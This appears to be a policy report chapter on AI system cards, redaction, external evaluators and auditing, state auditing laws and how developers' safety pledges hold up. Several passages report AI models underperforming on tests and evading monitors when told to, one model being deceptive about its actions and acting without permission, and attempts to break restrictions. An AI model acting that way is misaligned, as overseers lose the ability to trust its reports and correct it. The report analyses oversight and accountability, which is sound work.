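Anthropic and OpenAI both put a summary at the front of their system cards in September 2026, and many readers will read nothing else. The table compares the executive summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. The overview is also the opening section of the full Astra card.

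| Item | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) | GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Abilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones | "Critical" level for cyberattacks |
| Automating AI research | Far from replacing research staff | Not among the seven headline points |
| Safeguards during tests | Production extras off in tests of agents; one test used a variant with reduced safety training | Left mostly to the full card, where many tests ran without them |
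| Unfavourable result | Refused malicious requests to agents at the lowest rate of the models compared | Can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to |
| Overall risk | Catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" | No overall level |

Both companies volunteered unfavourable findings. OpenAI wrote that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well people can detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning and actions, had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also underperform on tests undetected when testers told it to. This admission is serious because it weakens the evidence from any test that relies on reading the model's reasoning.

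OpenAI framed five of its seven points as comparisons with earlier models. A reader can learn from "Better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" that the model improved, but not whether it is good enough, because a model can be safer than a poor predecessor and still be unsafe. Anthropic made more absolute judgements, such as "low" risk, but a reader has to know what Anthropic means by "low" and trust how it reached that judgement. OpenAI doesn't name the person or committee that approved the release in its overview. Anthropic is equally unclear about who made its decision on chemical and biological capabilities, which its summary attributes to "we".

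Anyone with ordinary access to the models can check some of the claims. They can measure how often each model refuses harmful or harmless requests with its usual safeguards on, and they can rerun a public test such as HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions. OpenAI also published how it adjusts scores on the professional version of that test. The adjustment deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's raw score was 68.2, and its average answer was 3,185 characters long. The deduction is therefore 1.47 × 1,185/500, or about 3.5 points, which gives the adjusted score of 64.7 that OpenAI reported.

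Readers have to take the company's word for other claims. OpenAI's finding that Astra received about half as many serious misbehaviour flags comes from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which outsiders do not have. Anthropic used internal measures to conclude that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in its pace of development, and added that external testing was consistent with this conclusion. But one of the testers, METR (2026), explained that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

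Publishing more numbers does not by itself make a claim testable. OpenAI released perplexity figures, which measure how well its successive models predict text, to help create a common measure of progress. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and third parties cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledged that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories.

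xAI disclosed much less when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. It published no system card with the model, so for about six weeks a reader could not have filled in a single row of the table above. The card that followed on 20 August reported scores on biology and cybersecurity tests, but people had by then been using the model without them. This is an older case than the two September cards, and it shows a gap in timing more than xAI's present practice.

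### What a transparency score measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares developers' openness more systematically. In its third edition, published in December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each, using public documents and information that the companies supplied. The indicators cover how a company builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it after release.

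The average score was about 40, down from 58 in the 2024 edition. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the use and effects of their models. The drop does not reliably show that companies became more secretive, because the researchers added new indicators and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

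The index measures openness, so a high score would not show that a model is safe. A company reporting that half of all attacks get through its safeguards would earn the point for publishing test results, while one that keeps a rate of 1% secret would not. IBM's score of 95 also reflects its openness, and IBM has fewer severe dangers to report because its models are well behind the most capable ones. The index is better suited to finding subjects on which a whole industry discloses nothing. Legislators could then require companies to disclose that information.

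### Before internal use, at release and afterwards

It makes sense to publish a system card on release day, when customers are deciding whether to use the model. But models can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and some are never released. OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive about its own actions and pushed ahead with tasks without permission (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). A disclosure duty tied only to release would not have required OpenAI to publish anything about that model. Anthropic partly closes this gap by covering unreleased models in its risk reports.

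If a company published its evidence before internal use, outsiders could object while it still had time to change course. But it would also reveal its plans to competitors, and the results would be provisional. OpenAI tightened its controls on training after the Hugging Face incident, and only later concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level. One workable compromise is to notify the regulator confidentially before internal use and publish a card at release. Some laws already set deadlines for particular documents.

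After release, the company should correct the card openly. OpenAI's change log shows that the company revised Astra's HealthBench scores on 22 September, 19 days after publication, because it had misconfigured the test. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) changed the alignment risk in the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. The September card for Opus 5.5 gives the level as "low" again and refers to the August Risk Report. If Anthropic had replaced the June file without a dated log, readers could not tell that the first change fixed an editing mistake and the second reflected a less favourable assessment.

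### Redaction

A company may have sound reasons to withhold some of its evidence. The exact questions in a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and a description of a monitor's blind spots could help a thief or a misbehaving model evade it. A full account of the training method would benefit competitors. The company can usually remove such details without hiding the result they support.

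| Reason | Only in the regulator's version | Also in the public version |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous detail | The laboratory tasks and the model's answers | Number of tasks, scores, and how novices did without the model |
| Security | How the monitors work and where they fail | Share of test attacks caught, who ran them and when |
| Trade secrets | Training methods and data sources | Whether a change in training led to new tests, and their results |

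Trade secrecy is the easiest of these reasons to abuse, because hiding a training method mostly benefits the company, while hiding the recipe for a weapon benefits the public. A company can also cite security to hide an embarrassing weakness. Many security reasons no longer apply once the company has fixed the fault, so the regulator could set a date for publishing the withheld passage.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, agreed terms in November 2026 for two reports on OpenAI. The terms, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions, so readers can learn how much the argument depended on the missing information. Apollo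 cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

The same approach works for a company's own documents. The developer would give the regulator a full version and publish a summary with the same numbered claims, marking each removal and giving the reason for it. The regulator would check whether the full evidence supported the summary's conclusions and publish its finding. If the full version contained six failed tests and the summary mentioned two, the regulator could require a correction without releasing anything dangerous.

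This arrangement requires the regulator to have staff who understand the evidence, and every additional copy of a hazardous document is another that someone could steal. Independent researchers also lose the chance to find errors that both the company and the regulator have missed. These drawbacks are a reason to keep the confidential part small and to give vetted researchers access to some of it.

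### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases during training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes, which can also teach the model to cheat. OpenAI wrote that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but called this an "aspirational north star" because AI systems change in unexpected ways as they become more capable.

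The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors it. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's account in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, a colleague from another team then writes a dissenting report, looking for holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond, and the case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

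OpenAI put at least some of this into practice within weeks, introducing safety cases by 18 November. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI's new control system requires an approved safety justification for every research task in which a model acts as an agent. The software that runs the model needs this system's permission before it produces an answer, so staff can stop a task within 35 seconds by refusing it.

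Under the guidelines, the public would see much less than internal oversight bodies, which can read the safety case, and auditors, who get enough access to verify it. After a serious incident, the company tells affected third parties as soon as possible, and it publishes its findings and planned improvements once it has investigated. If a training run ends without such an incident, the public might never learn of the dissenting report or the risks that the leaders accepted. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines also don't cover internal or external deployment.

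Outsiders can wait weeks to learn that a developer has resumed training. OpenAI had halted training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access in September. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, but announced this only on 23 October. A short notice on the day could have named the people who approved the restart and listed the new safeguards and any unresolved objections, while the full case stayed with the regulator and the auditors.

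How much the public learns would also depend on what OpenAI counts as an incident. The blogger thezvi called the proposal a good aspirational list, but doubted that completing it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted a model's attempt to break its restrictions to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Under a narrower definition, OpenAI's own guidelines would not require it to tell anyone outside the company about failed escape attempts, even repeated ones.

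## Having outsiders check the claims

Outsiders need to see a company's records to discover what its reports leave out, such as failed escape attempts. By October 2026, nearly 30 countries had backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation of AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But outside assessors do several jobs, and a company can truthfully say that outsiders checked its model even if they did only the easiest one.

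### Four kinds of check

An assessor can test the model, review the company's own tests, audit whether the company followed its safety framework, or work inside the company and review its decisions as it makes them.

| Check | Access needed | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | The model, ideally with safeguards off and its reasoning visible | What this version did in these tests | That the model lacks an ability the testers failed to draw out |
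| Reviewing the company's tests | Full results, methods and the staff who ran them | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | Whether the company held back other tests |
| Auditing compliance | Contracts, logs, minutes and interviews | Whether the company did what it promised | Whether the promise was strict enough |
| Continuous review from inside | A standing right to see systems, documents and meetings | How the company makes decisions, including those on unreleased models | What happens where the reviewer has no access |

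Suppose an outside tester reports that 18% of novices completed the hypothetical developer's laboratory tasks with the model's help, below the developer's 25% threshold. A reviewer with the full results might notice that the novices had only one afternoon, while a real attacker could spend months. An auditor might find from the logs that the tester tested an older version of the model. Someone working inside the company could have spotted the wrong version on the first day, in time to repeat the test.

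Testing also has limits that better access cannot remove. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to make sure that results reveal much about settings other than the ones tested. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, added that results vary for more reasons when evaluators test several agents working together instead of a single model. OpenAI's admission that Astra could underperform on tests undetected, when told to, also matters for outside testers. Specialists can still find dangers that a company's own staff would not think to look for, but because of these limits, their tests are better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling one out.

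### How much assessors get to see

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators assess their models. They are exempt if they have shown that a model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, summarised what the evaluators should get, including the model's written reasoning, data on its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. A tester who has only the public version may learn how often the model refuses to help, but little about how much it could help someone who got past the refusals.

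In late 2025, the institute also compared the access developers gave. Most of the details came from the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Deepest access | Longest continuous access before release | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | No filters or training to refuse harmful requests | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 | Company approves pre-release findings; evaluators can freely publish their own tests of the released model |
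| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters off | Over 3 weeks, up to 5 | Company staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | No filters or training to refuse harmful requests | Over 5 weeks | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | An early version of the model | Not given | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |

The hypothetical developer promised 20 working days, or about four weeks, so OpenAI's longest period would have broken that promise. xAI reported the longest access but did not name its evaluators, so outsiders could not ask them to confirm it. OpenAI's external tests also finished after its staff were already using GPT-5 widely, so the tests could inform the release decision but came too late to protect against problems inside the company. The institute found no mention of external testing for the Meta, DeepSeek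 and Alibaba models it examined.

### Auditing the commitment on biological testing

The hypothetical developer promised an outside assessor 20 working days of access to each new model or major update, both with safeguards on and with them off. Suppose it released a new model on 12 February 2027 and, by the end of June, nine updates that it classed as minor. In July, an auditor with no connection to the assessor checks whether the developer kept its promise.

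The auditor first obtains the wording of the standard that was in force on 4 January, when testing began, and splits it into statements that are either true or false. It settles any unclear terms before looking at the evidence, because afterwards it could choose definitions that produced a convenient result. For example, "access" could mean that the assessor had a password or that the model actually worked. The auditor counts a day of access only if the assessor could run tests both with and without safeguards.

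Next, the assessor lists the evidence that would prove each statement and looks for a second source outside the company's control. For the 20 days, the company's server logs should match the assessor's own record of its test runs.

The auditor then gets the assessor's contract and payment records, the server logs and the minutes of the board's safety committee. It also asks for the digital fingerprints of the model files, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file. The auditor should watch staff export the logs, because a spreadsheet prepared in advance could be missing lines.

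Interviews help explain the records. The auditor speaks separately to the engineer who set up the accounts, the head of safety and the assessor's lead tester, without a manager in the room. The engineer says a security review delayed the version without safeguards until 20 January. The tester says the company refused to move the end date. The auditor now knows to ask for the emails about the extension, which were not on its list.

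After that, the auditor checks a sample of the company's decisions. If two of the nine "minor" updates were really major, an auditor who picked three at random would miss both about 42% of the time (7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7). The auditor should therefore examine all nine, and use sampling when there are thousands of records. The auditor also reruns part of the biology test on a stored copy of the released model to see whether the score matches the published one.

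| Promise | What the paperwork shows | What the full audit finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 working days, safeguards on and off | Contract and published dates give 4 to 29 January | The version without safeguards worked from 20 January, giving 8 days | Broken |
| Access to the version planned for release | A letter from the company confirms it | The file fingerprints match | Kept |
| Report five working days before release | Report dated 5 February | Email records confirm delivery that day | Kept |
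| Novices' success rate below 25% | Report gives 20% | 3 of 15 novices succeeded; the assessor had planned to test 40 | Not established |
| Outside testing of every major update | The company lists no major updates | One "minor" update gave the model a new tool | Broken |

An auditor that checked only the paperwork would have passed the company on every line and missed how the short access affected the safety result. Suppose the model's true success rate with novices was 30%, above the 25% threshold. A trial with 15 novices would still give a result below 25% about 30% of the time, compared with about 20% for a trial with 40. By cutting the assessor's time, the company made it about one and a half times as likely that such a model would appear to be under the threshold.

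The auditor then writes an opinion that the company complied, complied with stated exceptions, or did not comply, or that there was too little evidence to decide. Here the company did not comply, because outside access was the main point of the commitment. The auditor reports each exception with the promise concerned, the evidence, the company's explanation and a suggested remedy, and lists anything it was unable to see. The opinion covers whether the company kept its promises, not whether the model is dangerous. If the company had set its threshold at 60% and kept every promise, it would have received a clean opinion for a model that might be much more dangerous.

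### Why assessors may hold back

An assessor has to be willing to write that opinion. In October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers so that the developers will want to keep working with them. CalMatters reported his testimony the following month.

The remark is significant because METR depends less on developers' money than a commercial auditor would. It took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But it still needs the companies to give it access, so banning payments from developers would leave much of the pressure in place.

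Assessors that rely on fees from developers may also be reluctant to criticise them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. There are few frontier developers, so an auditor that specialises in them depends heavily on each one. An auditor with five clients paying equal fees would lose 20% of its income if one left, while an accounting firm with 500 such clients would lose 0.2%.

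Companies may also review drafts for legitimate reasons, such as correcting factual mistakes and removing details that could help an attacker. Review becomes a threat when the company can change the conclusions or choose which ones people see. The Future of Life Institute recorded that, in late 2025, OpenAI had the final say over which parts of an evaluator's report went into OpenAI's system cards. Readers would not know what OpenAI had left out unless the evaluator also published its own report, as METR did for GPT-5.

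An assessor also learns less if employees are afraid to talk. CNBC reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and an auditor who relied on interviews would have to take that into account, whoever is right about the dismissals.

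*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator with that background might have a reason to exaggerate a danger, just as one paid by the developer might have a reason to play it down. Publishing the evaluators' methods helps with both concerns because other specialists can then check the work.

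### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy deals with a different source of pressure.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The state can exclude incompetent or compromised auditors | The company can still pick the most lenient licensed auditor |
| Assignment by the state | The company cannot choose or replace its auditor | The state needs enough knowledge to choose well |
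| Pooled fees | No single company can cut off an auditor's income | The company still controls access |
| Publication rights | The company cannot bury an unfavourable finding | The company may show less to an auditor that can publish more |

Licensing auditors has the most support in current proposals. A bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors (Reuters, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*). In November, a panel appointed by California's governor recommended licensing and asked the state to consider assigning auditors itself. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the panel's report but noted that it left the legislature to decide who pays and who selects the auditors (Governor of California, *What they are saying*, 2026).

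Pooled fees would work best if a public agency also assigned the auditors. Suppose five developers each pay $4 million a year into a fund, and the agency uses the $20 million to hire auditors and assign them to developers. An auditor that criticises one developer then earns the same the next year, and the developer cannot replace it with a friendlier one. If the developers chose their own auditors and the fund only paid the bills, an auditor would still want to please them so that they hired it again. Anthropic favours pooled or government funding in the long term, according to CNBC.

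Neither measure gives the auditor access to a company's records, staff and models. That requires a legal right of access, along with the right to publish any refusal. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI provide a contractual version of part of this, by allowing Apollo to explain how a deletion affects its conclusions. Unlike a statutory right, a contractual one ends if the company declines to renew the contract.

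### What California and Illinois require

California and Illinois passed three laws on AI auditing in 2026, but only the Illinois law makes a developer hire an auditor.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sets up | A state designation for expert auditors | A public register of AI auditors | Annual audits of large frontier developers |
| Date in the statute | Criteria by 1 January 2028 | Register open by 1 January 2029 | From 1 January 2028 |
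| Must a developer hire an auditor? | No | No | Yes |
| Who receives the audit report? | Not specified | The audited company | The company, which publishes a redacted copy |

Governor Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. CalMatters reported in November that he had since sped up their implementation, so the state may act before the dates in the statutes.

SB 813 creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation. By the start of 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating these auditors and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider an auditor's technical expertise and its freedom from control by the company it assesses. That company may pay the auditor reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend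 on the result. To develop the criteria, the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The law expressly does not require any developer to engage one of these organisations. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. SB 813 therefore does more to define a good auditor than to ensure that anyone uses one. It would matter more if a later law required audits and accepted only designated auditors.

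The compulsory part of AB 1405 applies to auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A researcher who only tests a model for dangerous abilities would probably fall outside this definition.

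A registered auditor cannot audit its own work, so a firm that designed a developer's biology tests could not later audit them. It also cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. The auditor must keep its reports and supporting records for at least ten years. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards count as meeting the law's independence rules.

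An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor hoping for a better-paid position at a developer could therefore write a lenient report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told a committee that a register was premature because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, and that it would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The final timetable partly addresses her objection, since SB 813's criteria should exist a year before the register's deadline. But to join the register, an auditor mainly has to supply information and pay a fee. The agency must state that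 registration is not an endorsement, though a customer could still mistake a registration number for a mark of quality.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as the first state law to require independent annual audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The act applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. If a company first qualifies after the audit requirement takes effect, the requirement applies to it 90 days later.

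Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework, complied with it and made the required disclosures. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The audit provisions do not expressly mention interviews or access to the model, so a developer might try to resist the steps that caught the hypothetical company.

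The auditor must say whether the developer "substantially complied", describe material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor must disclose its methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The developer makes those redactions itself. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive a redacted copy. Unless they can get the original another way, they cannot tell whether a removed paragraph contained a trade secret or an embarrassing failure.

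### Evaluators inside the companies

With an annual audit, outsiders learn of a problem months after it happened. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon endorsed the idea. Such an evaluator at the hypothetical developer could have noticed on 4 January that the version without safeguards did not work, and the company could have moved the release date.

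Anthropic moved first, announcing in September that it would embed employees of Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. CNBC reported that Anthropic is paying for this work directly. Anthropic was also talking to METR and other non-profits that planned to try out parts of the arrangement with their own money. It acknowledged that there was no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

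OpenAI was slower to give details. In October it said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, and by November it had agreed terms with Apollo Research for two reports. The companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. A company could meet that deadline by hiring one auditor for a single review, without giving anybody continuous access.

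Evaluators' rights matter more than whether they work on site. An on-site evaluator with no right to see training logs may learn less than an auditor who visits for a month with full access. Evaluators also need someone outside the company to report to. If they can raise concerns only with its managers, they do much the same job as its internal safety staff. On-site evaluators may also become less willing to criticise people they see every day. The company could limit this by rotating them every year or so, though each newcomer would need time to learn how its systems work.

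### How much an audit can assure

Two auditors can both report finding no problems after doing very different amounts of work. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show this difference. They range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

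In the hypothetical audit, the paperwork check could show that the documents were consistent with the commitment. The full audit could support a conclusion about what the company did, unless someone had falsified both the server logs and the assessor's records. To rule that out, the auditor would need its own monitoring on the servers from the start. Each step costs more and is more intrusive, so it makes sense to demand the highest level only for the claims that matter most, such as whether a company has contained a model it knows is dangerous.

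Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the largest companies. Even a $5 million annual audit would cost any developer covered by the Illinois law less than 1% of its revenue, and the law's revenue threshold exempts start-ups.

The shortage of experts is harder to solve with money. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the evaluation industry was "not robust enough right now". If each annual audit took ten specialists three months, auditing six developers would take 15 person-years annually, and permanent teams of five inside each company would need another 30 people. These people would have to come from the same small group that developers want to hire.

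Staff in this field already move between employers, as *Trust but Verify* (2026) illustrates. This Carnegie Endowment report, by Scott Singer and others, concluded that California needed to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. By the time it appeared in November, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. The report disclosed all of these moves, and they do not suggest that anyone acted improperly. But they show how hard it would be to staff an audit with people who have never worked for a developer and never will.

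Outside audits can make a model less secure, because each person with access to its weights or the company's defences gives a thief another possible way in. The Illinois General Assembly therefore allows developers to make auditors work on site and to restrict their notes and copies. Those restrictions could also stop an auditor from analysing a large set of logs with its own tools, or from keeping proof of a finding that the company later disputes. They are also hard to reconcile with California's rule that registered auditors keep their supporting records for ten years. To serve both states with one audit, an audit firm might have to leave sealed records with the developer or an independent third party.

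The last objection is that a weak audit can be worse than none, because people relax once someone has checked. The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* made this case in 2025 against an early version of SB 813, comparing private AI auditors to the credit rating agencies that failed before the 2008 financial crisis. Under that version, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. This would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

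Legislators dropped the presumption. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit that followed a recognised standard, but the audit does not settle the case. AB 1405 also offers some protection, because auditors must list in their reports anything within scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in their access. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require the company to publish that list when it advertises a favourable opinion.

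## How company standards have held up without enforcement

Before 2026, an American developer that dropped a promise about severe risks usually had little to fear beyond bad publicity. The record since 2023 is therefore a rough test of how long a standard lasts when nobody can punish a company for lowering it. Researchers have scored companies on their public promises, and a watchdog has accused several companies of evading or ignoring theirs. Some developers have also held back models even though doing so hurt them.

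### The White House commitments at the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 promises to the White House, using documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. For each of 30 yes-or-no indicators, they judged whether the documents showed that the company had done what it promised. The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

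The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60%. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models. They may have taken their promises more seriously, but the commitments also suited them better, since some made little sense for a signatory that develops few models of its own.

The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero.

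A zero meant that the researchers had not found good enough published evidence, not that the company had broken its promise. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company that guarded its weights well but told nobody how would therefore score zero, while one that posted a detailed security policy but didn't follow it would get full marks.

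The study also can't show how much the promises changed what companies did, because a company that already tested its models for dangers earned the point anyway. Wang and colleagues criticised the White House for creating no way to monitor the companies or inform the public. They suggested that signatories report after six months on what they had done about each commitment. The scores are now out of date, since they predate many of the safety frameworks in force and every model released since 2024.

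### The Future of Life Institute's grades in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators. For the July edition, the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven researchers and policy specialists graded each company from A to F in six areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot tell how far the reviewers disagreed.

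| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety (preventing loss of control and similar catastrophes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
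| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F |

Four companies' overall grades fell and only Meta's rose. Some of the change may come from two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The overall grades also cover topics such as privacy and watermarking, so they only loosely reflect whether a company kept its promises on severe risks.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Two of the indicators credit companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence, neither of which makes a model safer. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises developers that publish their model weights and let customers choose the safety controls.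 That is a reasonable complaint about tests of a model's built-in safeguards, but it doesn't explain the F for safety frameworks, because a company that publishes its weights can also publish a framework.

The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. This finding depends less on the reviewers' outlook, because anyone can compare a company's old and new policies.

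Anthropic and OpenAI still endorse, in principle, the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, however, all of them support a pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on identical terms that others can verify. No company offered to pause first, and none defined what would start or end a pause or who would decide. Companies facing the payoffs in the first section's table would behave this way.

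### Breaking a rule or reinterpreting it

A company breaks a rule if it acts against text that is still in force. It reinterprets the rule if it claims the text never covered the case, and rewrites it if it changes the text before acting. Outsiders need evidence of what the company did to prove a breach, and a neutral judge to settle a disputed interpretation. Anyone who kept the old version can spot a rewrite.

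The clearest breaches involve promises to publish something, which outsiders can check without access to the company. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, promised a safety framework when it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu still had not published one. xAI published a full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account of the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them.

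xAI's framework barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after publishing it, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company explained that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher treats this as a case of ignoring a rule, and argues that the danger of losing control is greater, if anything, when a model acts as an agent. If xAI had written an exception for coding models into the framework beforehand, its explanation would be convincing. An exception that a company announces only after a failed test is hard to distinguish from a breach. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit.

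The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was about what a rule meant. OpenAI released this coding model in February 2026 and classified it as its first with High cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project alleged that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

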